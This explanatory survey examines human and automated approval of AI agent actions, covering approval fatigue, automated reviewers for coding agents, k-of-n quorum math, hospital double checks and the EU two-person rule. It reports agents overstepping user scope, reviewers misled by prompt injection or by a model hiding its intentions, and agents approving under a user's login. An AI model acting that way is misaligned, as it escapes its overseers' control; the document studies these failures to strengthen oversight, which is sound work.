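Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the person to review, including all seven excessive ones. That group approved 46.1% of the seven. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Eighteen actions are too few to test fatigue over a working day, but Yan's results suggest that people approve many actions they never asked for even when they are still fresh.

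Reviewers approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, and the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That rate fell to 43.3% with the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% with the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. A display that linked the pending action to the steps behind it lowered the rate to 24.2%, though this last drop could be due to chance.

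The fuller display raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, which adds about 14 minutes over 50 prompts, and lowered approval of safe requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half of the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a developer whose last hundred prompts were harmless.

A clearer display can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user and tested the new version with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

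*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports the same misplaced confidence among programmers. Its 36 participants used a coding agent whose code sometimes contained defects that the automatic checks missed. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made them more attentive, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and reviewing finished code is different from approving a command. But if the effect holds, an occasional alarm will not keep an approver alert for long.

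People do even worse when nobody has told them to look for problems. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25%. Participants with advanced technical skills did no better than the rest. Expertise may help people find bugs without making them more likely to suspect the tool. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people.

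Supervision helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites that use manipulative designs to steer visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions as a result.

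### How automated reviewers work

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but has no network access. To act outside the sandbox, it must request approval. A separate model then reviews the request based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage.

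OpenAI illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from its own staff's use of Codex. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no review. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. These figures show how many interruptions the reviewer prevented, but not whether any of the 713 approved actions was a mistake.

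Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no review. For most other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons step by step before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%.

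The gain in convenience came with some risk. Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate of the full process could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

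The two companies give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic's model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the reviewer, and instructions planted in tool output don't reach it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer also receives tool output and the agent's visible messages. These can help it work out what a command will affect, but they also expose it to more text that an outsider may have written.

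Both products tell the agent why the reviewer blocked an action, and both intervene after repeated denials. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI also lets a user override a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action, which makes the override a form of approval binding. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

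### Where automated reviewers fail

In Trębacz and colleagues' tests on artificial cases, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of the main kinds. Anthropic had an outside firm, Apollo Research, attack auto mode. After improvements, auto mode missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%.

Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence that the reviewer helps, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all attacks without one, with only 0.09% succeeding. The extra protection could prevent more attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate was 19.03% under full access and 5.83% under Auto-review.

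The results are much worse when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks to stress-test auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used those tasks to test Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The user means only their own files but doesn't say so, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's. Across such tasks, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions, so they did not reliably distinguish legitimate actions from out-of-scope ones.

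This is compatible with the 89% that auto mode caught in Anthropic's experiment, where the danger was plain from the command itself. In the vague tasks, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool output, so the reviewer had no access to it. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model did not reliably help. A human approver has an advantage on these requests if the approval prompt shows who owns the files, because the user knows whose files they meant.

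When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which files, owner and environment the task covered, the reviewers approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions. In a repeat run without the sentence, they approved 67% to 92% of the same actions. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions when they had the sentence. When the agents redid the tasks with the sentence in view, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will leave things out.

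Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, the Codex reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects would be small or reversible. A company that wants its reviewer to enforce a boundary has to tell it that low risk doesn't excuse a lack of permission.

### Replacing routine prompts

The strongest argument for using an automated reviewer is that many users have already stopped reviewing requests. For the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with approval prompts off, even a reviewer that misses one overeager action in six is a clear improvement. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. An automated reviewer also checks the five-hundredth command as thoroughly as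 the first.

Anthropic acted on this argument in August 2026 by making auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

People may not judge the remaining requests any better. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, in which the method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more than how well they corrected it. Yan's participants were no stricter with ten prompts than with eighteen. A person who hears from the agent three times in 10,000 actions may also lose track of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects this to the "irony of automation", the idea from research on earlier automated systems that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person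 to step in reliably.

Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still recommends that people review such changes. Companies using it must therefore choose which actions a person should review. Trębacz and colleagues don't guarantee that OpenAI's reviewer is secure, and they report that testers misled it into approving commands. A model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. It could also do damage inside the sandbox, because the reviewer checks only requests to leave it.

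A stolen account is a different problem, because these reviewers are built to respect the user's wishes. OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky actions if the user has explicitly asked for them. Anthropic's reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the user can switch out of auto mode or run the command by hand. A thief with a developer's login can do the same, so one account is still enough to carry out a risky action.

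## How much does a second approver add?

A second approver adds a lot of protection against a stolen account, but much less against a bad request that looks normal. In a team of six, requiring two approvals instead of one can cut the chance that a thief holds enough accounts from about 5.9% to 0.15%. But testers in Anthropic's experiment caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two people who each review that well would together catch about 25%, and fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, and researchers have struggled to show that these checks reduce errors.

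### How k-of-n approval works

Suppose the online shop names six finance managers and requires any two of them to approve a refund above $1,000. This is a 2-of-6 rule, and it works like this:

1. The agent proposes a refund. The payment system holds it and records the account number and amount.
2. The system asks the managers to approve or refuse.
3. It counts each manager once, and counts only approvals of that exact refund.
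4. When the second approval arrives, the system pays the refund.
5. If the request expires first, the system cancels it.

The shop also has to decide what a refusal does. If a refusal only withholds an approval, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop a request, which is five here, so two managers could approve a refund that the other four refused. Alternatively, the shop could let any single refusal stop the request.

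### Stolen accounts and absent managers

Suppose each of six managers' accounts has an independent 1% chance of being controlled by a thief. If any one manager can approve a refund, the thief needs only one account, and the chance of controlling at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. That is nearly six times the risk if only one manager could approve refunds.

Under the 2-of-6 rule, one stolen account is no longer enough. The chance that exactly one of the six is stolen is 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵, or about 5.7%. Subtracting this from the 5.9% leaves about 0.15%. For any k and n, with p as the chance for each account, the formula is:

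P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The same formula gives how often a request can get through when some managers are asleep or on holiday. If each manager is reachable 90% of the time, a 2-of-2 rule works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so almost one request in five has to wait. A 2-of-4 rule fails only when nobody or one manager is reachable, so it works 1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 99.6% of the time.

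| Rule | Chance that a thief has enough accounts | Chance that enough managers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 90% |
| 1-of-6 | 5.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| 2-of-4 | 0.06% | 99.6% |
| 2-of-6 | 0.15% | 99.99% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.002% | 99.9% |

When two approvals are required, increasing the number of possible approvers from two to four makes theft about six times as likely to succeed, but still far less likely than with a single approver. A 2-of-3 or 2-of-4 rule is therefore better than a single approver for both security and availability.

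These figures depend heavily on the accounts being independent of one another, which is hard to achieve. The six managers probably sign in through the same identity service. If there is a 0.5% chance that a thief controls that service, and with it every account, the risk under the 2-of-6 rule rises from 0.15% to about 0.65%. Requiring three approvals would lower it only to about 0.5%, because the risk from the shared service remains however many approvals are required. A thief may also create a second account instead of stealing one, as reportedly happened at Stryker. Physical security keys would help the shop, but not if one administrator can replace everybody's key.

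Absences can be related too. A public holiday may take all six managers away at once, whatever the table says.

### When both reviewers miss the same thing

Careless approvals need a different calculation from stolen accounts, because a bad request can get through when reviewers fail to notice the problem. Let q be the chance that one reviewer misses a bad request. If two reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is q².

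Real reviewers often miss the same things, and the correlation ρ measures how strongly their misses go together. Score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The chance that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

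The probability that both reviewers miss a bad request rises from q² when ρ = 0 to q when ρ = 1, at which point the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the second reviewer lowers the miss rate by (1 − ρ)q(1 − q). This gain is largest when a single reviewer catches about half of the bad requests, and shrinks toward zero when reviewers catch nearly all or nearly none of them.

The testers were near the bottom of that range. They missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, so two independent reviewers like them would together catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would catch about 20%. Catching 90% would take sixteen independent reviewers of this quality on every command.

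Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose half of all bad requests are obvious and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer then misses 50% overall, so if their errors were independent, two reviewers would both miss 25%. But they both miss 1% of the obvious requests and 81% of the subtle ones, which averages 41%. The resulting correlation of 0.64 comes entirely from some requests being harder than others. Even with ten such reviewers, about a third of the subtle requests would get past all of them.

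Agents make this problem worse when every approver reads the same summary. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, so two such people would both approve about 30% even if their errors were independent. Volunteers working alone with the best display approved 24.2%. A company with poor approval screens may therefore gain more from fixing the screens than from adding a second approver.

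A large pool of approvers can also let more bad requests through if refusals don't stop a request. If each person approves 24.2% of bad requests and their errors are independent, a 2-of-6 system that keeps asking until two approve or all six have answered will approve a bad request about 45% of the time. The rate would be 24% with one approver and 6% with two who must both agree. The larger pool helps when people are away, but it increases the chance that a bad request reaches two lenient reviewers. Letting one refusal stop the request until someone resolves the objection prevents this.

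### Adding a person to an automated reviewer

A company might hope that people and automated reviewers make different mistakes. The tester study is a rare chance to check this, because it recorded both a person's decision and an automated reviewer's decision on each of 1,053 dangerous commands.

The testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed, and a person would have had to read 1,053 prompts to stop them. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the 937 (89.0%) that auto mode stopped alone.

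The testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, which were the ones where the company most needed them. They caught only 6 of those 116 commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands auto mode caught. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Because auto mode missed far less than the testers did, the correlation between their misses could not have exceeded 0.14, even if the testers had caught none of the 116. The actual correlation was about 0.09, more than half that maximum.

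The result also depends on whether the company lets a person overrule auto mode's blocks. If it does, and people decide as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both blocked would be stopped, and the protection would fall from 89% to 13%. In quorum terms, the company would be accepting either approval instead of requiring both.

The testers did not know what auto mode had decided. Someone who knows that a prompt has already passed an automated check might review it even less carefully, or more carefully because so few prompts remain, and we can't tell which from these counts. A person may also add more when requests are vague, because automated reviewers handle those much worse than plainly dangerous commands.

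### Double checks in hospitals

Nurses often have a colleague check the dose before they give a patient a high-risk drug. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases for evidence that this works and found 13 studies. Only three were of good quality, according to an editorial by Pfeiffer (2020), and one of those three found that double checks reduced errors. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) had reached a similar conclusion. Most of the studies they found relied only on nurses' opinions of whether double-checking helped, though three that reported numbers showed a modest fall in errors.

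The review found too little evidence to show whether double-checking works, but *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later meta-analysis, describes it as showing that double-checking is not effective. Most of the comparative studies didn't define or measure whether the second nurse had checked independently, so careful and perfunctory checks could both count as double checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted that good studies were lacking in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, but defended selective use of independent checks.

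Where researchers did find a benefit, it was small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses under single-checking and 2.12 under double-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, but preventing one error takes about 1,160 extra checks, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically. For a company, whether a second check is worthwhile would depend on the action. Reading 1,160 refund requests to prevent one $50 mistake is a waste of time, but the same effort might be worthwhile if the mistake would erase a customer database.

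*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports the most detailed observations, made as 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other. Primed checks were very common, but they were not associated with fewer or less severe errors than single-checking. This was not a randomized trial, so if nurses took more care to double-check the riskier doses, that could have hidden some benefit.

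In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff who double-checked drugs stopped none of the 29 ordering and preparation errors they could still have caught. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't recognize it as wrong. With only 29 errors, the true catch rate could be as high as about 10%, which would still be poor.

Two nurses' signatures don't establish that both nurses checked. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids safely, the median participant performed one of the seven parts of the double check. Checking the dose was the most common part, and 48% of participants did it. According to the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the risk is low.

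Second checks catch some errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies in community pharmacies where second checks found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, about half of them potentially significant. These figures don't show what share of all errors the second checks caught, because they don't include the errors that were missed.

A nurse checking a colleague's dose is looking for an honest mistake, so these studies are relevant to agent errors and careless approvers but not to stolen accounts. Nurses are also busy and get interrupted on the ward. A finance manager at a desk should find it easier to concentrate, although a refund notification may reach their phone during a meeting.

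Priming carries over most directly. A manager who opens a refund request and sees a colleague's approval, or reads the agent's confident explanation before the payment details, is primed much as a nurse would be. Software can prevent some of this more easily than a hospital ward can. The shop could hide each manager's decision until both have answered, and have the second manager enter the expected amount from the original order before seeing the agent's figure. These steps would make the checks more independent, but they wouldn't help if the original order were wrong.

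### More readers for the same code

Programmers also hope that more reviewers will find more mistakes. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) starts from Eric Raymond's maxim for open source software, that "many eyes make all bugs shallow". The argument is that good software emerges when many developers pool their experience to review code.

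In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) ran a controlled study in which they asked developers to look for vulnerable code in Anchor CMS, a web application for publishing websites. Code review research generally finds that developers recognize some kinds of security flaw, such as cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser), but overlook many others.

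How much another reader adds depends on which flaws each reader finds. Suppose an application has six flaws and each developer finds three. Two developers could find all six between them, or both could find the same three. A database specialist and a browser specialist should together find more of the six than two people with the same training. Choosing reviewers with different knowledge is therefore one way to reduce the correlation ρ.

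A second reader helps more with code review than with most agent requests. A long program can contain many flaws, so a second reviewer who finds only one still helps, and reviewers can take hours. An approver often has to approve or reject a short command, and if both approvers miss the one thing wrong with it, the second has not helped. The studies of code review are therefore more relevant to pull requests that agents open than to refunds they issue.

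### Shared responsibility

Adding a second approver can also change how carefully the first one works. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied a related problem called the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when they believe others will. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) connects this research to security and adds "pluralistic ignorance", in which everybody takes an ambiguous situation to be harmless because nobody else looks worried. A colleague's quick approval could similarly lead a reviewer to assume that an ambiguous request is harmless.

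Slacking can cancel the benefit of a second approver. If one person working alone catches a share c of bad requests, two independent reviewers do no better once each catches only 1 − √(1 − c). That break-even point is about 7% for people like the testers, who caught 13.6%, and about 51% for people who catch 76% alone, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best display. Each person's catch rate would have to drop by a third to a half before the second approver became useless, which is a large but not absurd drop.

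We can't tell from the bystander research how large the drop would be for agent requests. A bystander in a crowd can usually walk away unnoticed, while an approval system records a named person's answer, which should make people feel more responsible. But a manager reviewing the fortieth refund of the morning may feel less responsible than someone facing a rare, dramatic emergency. The nursing literature also lists diffuse responsibility among the problems with double-checking, even though both people sign their names.

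### Sagan's argument and the replies

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the general case against adding safeguards without thinking them through. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security and described three ways this might happen.

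Redundancy can fail through a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every safeguard at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints an example in which 40% of engine failures on an airliner destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing. An aircraft with one engine is then lost 1% of the time, one with two engines about 0.8%, and one with three about 1.2%, because there are more engines that can explode. Boeing used a similar analysis to choose two engines for its 777.

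If the shop also lets each of the six managers edit the approval rule alone, one stolen account is enough again, and the risk returns to 5.9%. Under a 2-of-6 rule that no manager can change alone, a single dishonest manager can't approve a payment. Sagan's fear that each new guard might be a traitor therefore applies more to rights that one person can use alone than to approvals that need a second person.

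Sagan called the loss of effort in a group "social shirking". Engineers can ignore it, he wrote, because spare machine parts, unlike people, aren't aware of one another. His remaining mechanism was overcompensation, in which people respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. He interpreted the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Managers dropped their support for postponing the launch when an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a second rubber seal, and the cold then disabled both seals. Others blame pressure to launch, or an organization that had come to accept deviations as normal. In an agent pipeline, overcompensation might mean raising the limit on payments the agent can propose from $1,000 to $100,000 because two people will look at them.

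In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect each other but objected that nobody knew how strongly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard was 75% effective, and each additional guard lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others to 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they otherwise act independently.

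| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 per extra guard | Multiply by 0.95 per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's pessimistic assumption, the second guard helps. The disagreement is mostly about the third and later ones. This suggests that an argument against large groups of guards should not count as an argument against two approvers. It doesn't prove that a second approver helps, since 75% is a generous starting point and subtracting 15 points from a 13.6% catch rate leaves nothing.

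Bunn also noted that a larger guard force allows two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. He found some evidence that hurried increases in guard numbers at US nuclear plants had led to overtired guards, weaker background checks and shorter training. Similarly, if a company suddenly requires two approvals for every agent action, busy people could end up approving requests they don't understand.

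Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished failures that spread from one component to another from failures with a common outside cause. This distinction helps in choosing a fix. Hiding the first manager's decision keeps it from swaying the second, but it doesn't help if an instruction planted by an outsider fools both. In that case, the managers need evidence that the outsider couldn't have written.

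Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. When the simulated organization hired guards faster than it could supervise them, common-mode errors caused the added guards to reduce security, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone didn't cause added guards to reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. The model assumes that infiltration becomes more likely as the guard force outgrows its supervisors, so the result shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, not that real guard forces behave this way.

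Bunn wanted measurements instead of more theory, so he proposed comparing guard forces of different sizes in the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already held with equipment resembling laser tag. Companies could test agent approvals the same way at much lower cost. They could add harmless test requests that reviewers should reject, randomly assign each to one reviewer or two, and count how many each arrangement stops. They would also need to include requests that reviewers should approve, because two people who can each veto an action will block more legitimate work.

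### The EU's two-person rule

European law will soon require two people to confirm one kind of AI output. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization using such a system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a stadium whose cameras identify a visitor as a banned fan couldn't turn him away because of the match until two such people had confirmed it.

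The requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception is wide, since police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of face recognition, but it applies only if such a law exists.

The rule requires confirmation by "natural persons", so neither an automated reviewer nor one employee with two accounts can supply the second confirmation. It is less strict about independence. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, who may come from the same organization or different ones. It also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic log entries of the separate verifications could be sufficient. Such a log can show that two people pressed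 a button but, as in hospitals, not that the second person looked at the face before looking at the first person's answer.

The European Commission's text also requires that the people who oversee any high-risk system can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This bias can weaken a two-person check because the same high match score can mislead both people.

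Article 14(5) does not cover an agent that issues refunds, deploys code or changes permissions, and most companies with agents do not have to follow it. It is a precedent for requiring two people by law where an error could seriously harm someone.

The rule also does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, moved the start date for this category of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Systems in use before the start date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

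## Who counts as a second person when an agent did the work?

An approver counts as a second person only if someone else asked for the agent's work. When an engineer requests a change from an agent and then approves it, the log shows two identities, but only one human made a decision. GitHub and GitLab normally don't count that engineer's approval. But GitHub has begun to let administrators count approvals from an AI reviewer, so one engineer may again be enough to get a change approved.

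### Four roles in a refund

An action that goes through an approval gate involves four roles:

1. The proposer decides what the action should be, such as which customer gets a refund and how much.
2. The approver decides whether it may go ahead.
3. The executor carries it out, and so holds the key that moves the money.
4. The owner of the approval rule decides who may approve and how many of them must.

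A dishonest proposer needs an approver's help, or at least inattention. The executor and the owner may not need anyone else, because an executor that doesn't check for an approval can pay anyone, and an owner who can edit the rule alone can appoint herself as approver.

An agent often fills two of the roles, because it drafts the refund and then sends it. This is acceptable if the payment system pays only when someone has approved that exact refund. The proposer is harder to identify. If Ana, the online shop's engineer, tells the agent to refund everyone who paid twice, she chooses the policy and the agent chooses the names and amounts. Both shaped the request, so both should count as proposers. A rule that counts only the account that submitted the request as the proposer will leave out Ana.

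### Fixed and per-transaction separation

Companies separate duties in two ways. Under fixed separation, no one holds two conflicting roles. The shop might have three clerks who only prepare refunds and three managers who only approve them. Under per-transaction separation, a person may hold both roles but can't perform both for the same item. All six employees could then prepare and approve refunds, but the system would stop anyone from approving a refund they had prepared.

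Either way, a refund takes two people. Fixed separation is slightly safer because a thief needs one account from each group. With the same 1% risk per account as before, the chance of that is (1 − 0.99³)², or about 0.09%. Under per-transaction separation, any two of the six accounts are enough, so the chance is the 0.15% calculated earlier for a 2-of-6 rule. But fixed separation is slightly less convenient. If each employee is again reachable 90% of the time, both groups have someone available 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.99% when any two people can handle a refund.

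A bigger difference is that per-transaction separation lets people trade favors. Dana can approve a colleague's refunds without checking them if he does the same for hers, but a clerk who never approves anything can't offer him that trade.

A company can apply fixed separation to agents by never letting an agent's account approve requests, as Microsoft Entra does with accounts that belong to programs. Per-transaction separation between people is harder to maintain once agents submit the requests, because the system has to identify the person behind each one, and an agent's account can hide that.

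### When the requester approves the agent's work

Suppose Ana asks an agent to raise the automatic refund limit in the payment code from $1,000 to $5,000. The agent writes the change and opens a pull request under its own name. Her company requires one approval and doesn't let authors approve their own work. Ana approves the pull request, and the system allows the merge because her name differs from the agent's.

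Ana's review has some value. She didn't write the code, so she may notice that the agent typed $50,000. But she won't question whether the limit should rise at all, and if a thief is using her account, the thief asked for the change and will approve it.

GitHub closes this gap for Copilot, its own agent. *Review output from Copilot* tells users that their approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count toward the required number, and that another reviewer has to approve it. An earlier version of GitHub's guidance was more explicit that this applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben supplied the two required approvals. If their agent had been Copilot, the shop would have needed a third person.

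GitLab reaches the same result by changing who counts as the author. When an agent creates a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), the platform attributes it to the human who started the agent. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it yourself for compliance purposes. The page cites SOC 2, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and other frameworks, which typically don't allow the same user to write a change and approve it for production.

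GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its developers, explains why the agent's account isn't the author of the merge request. By default, GitLab doesn't let people approve their own merge requests. If the agent's account were the author, this rule would stop the agent from approving but not the person who requested the work. Git, the underlying version control software, also records an author and a committer for each change. For changes the agent pushes directly, GitLab names the agent as author and the human as committer, so that an optional rule against approval by committers also stops the requester from approving.

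GitLab's method lets existing rules about authors apply unchanged. GitHub's record is arguably more accurate, since Ana may never have read the code. Both methods depend on the platform being able to identify who made the request, and sometimes it can't. A company may run another vendor's agent under an ordinary GitHub account, with nothing to link a pull request to Ana. On GitLab, scheduled automations run with no human user, so the agent's account is both author and committer. The person who wrote the schedule may therefore be able to approve the agent's changes.

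Reviewers can also become proposers partway through. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Commands that steer an agent made up 25.9% of human review comments on the agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on the human ones. If Ben tells the agent to rewrite the refund function and then approves the result, he is approving his own idea. GitHub has an optional rule that bars the last person to push code from approving it, but the rule won't stop Ben because the agent made the last push. A strict team would treat anyone who gave the agent a substantive instruction as a proposer and ask somebody else to approve.

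### Whose login the agent uses

An agent that works under its user's login is a worse problem, because it can approve as well as propose. Suppose Ben's refund request is waiting for Ana's approval, and her agent is signed in as her. Unless something else prevents it, the agent can press "Approve", and the log will record it as Ana's decision. If Ben's request also came from an agent using his login, the refund will carry both their names even though neither of them made a decision.

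Giving the agent a separate account fixes this, because the payment system can then refuse approvals from that account and an investigator can tell the agent's actions from Ana's. But the separate account also let Ana approve her own request, so the system needs to record both who acted and on whose behalf.

GitLab authorizes an agent's requests with a token, a secret code that belongs to the agent's account and carries the ID of the human who started the work. A request succeeds only if both the agent's account and the human have access. If a user with the more powerful Maintainer role starts an agent that has the Developer role, the agent works as a Developer. At AWS, by contrast, the agent reportedly received all of the engineer's permissions. Recent versions of GitLab also record both names in the audit log, listing the agent's account "on behalf of" the user.

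The overlap can still be larger than intended, because a GitLab agent can reach every project that both it and the user can access, including projects where the user has never run it. GitLab warns that if several features share one agent account, the same account might appear to both create and review a merge request.

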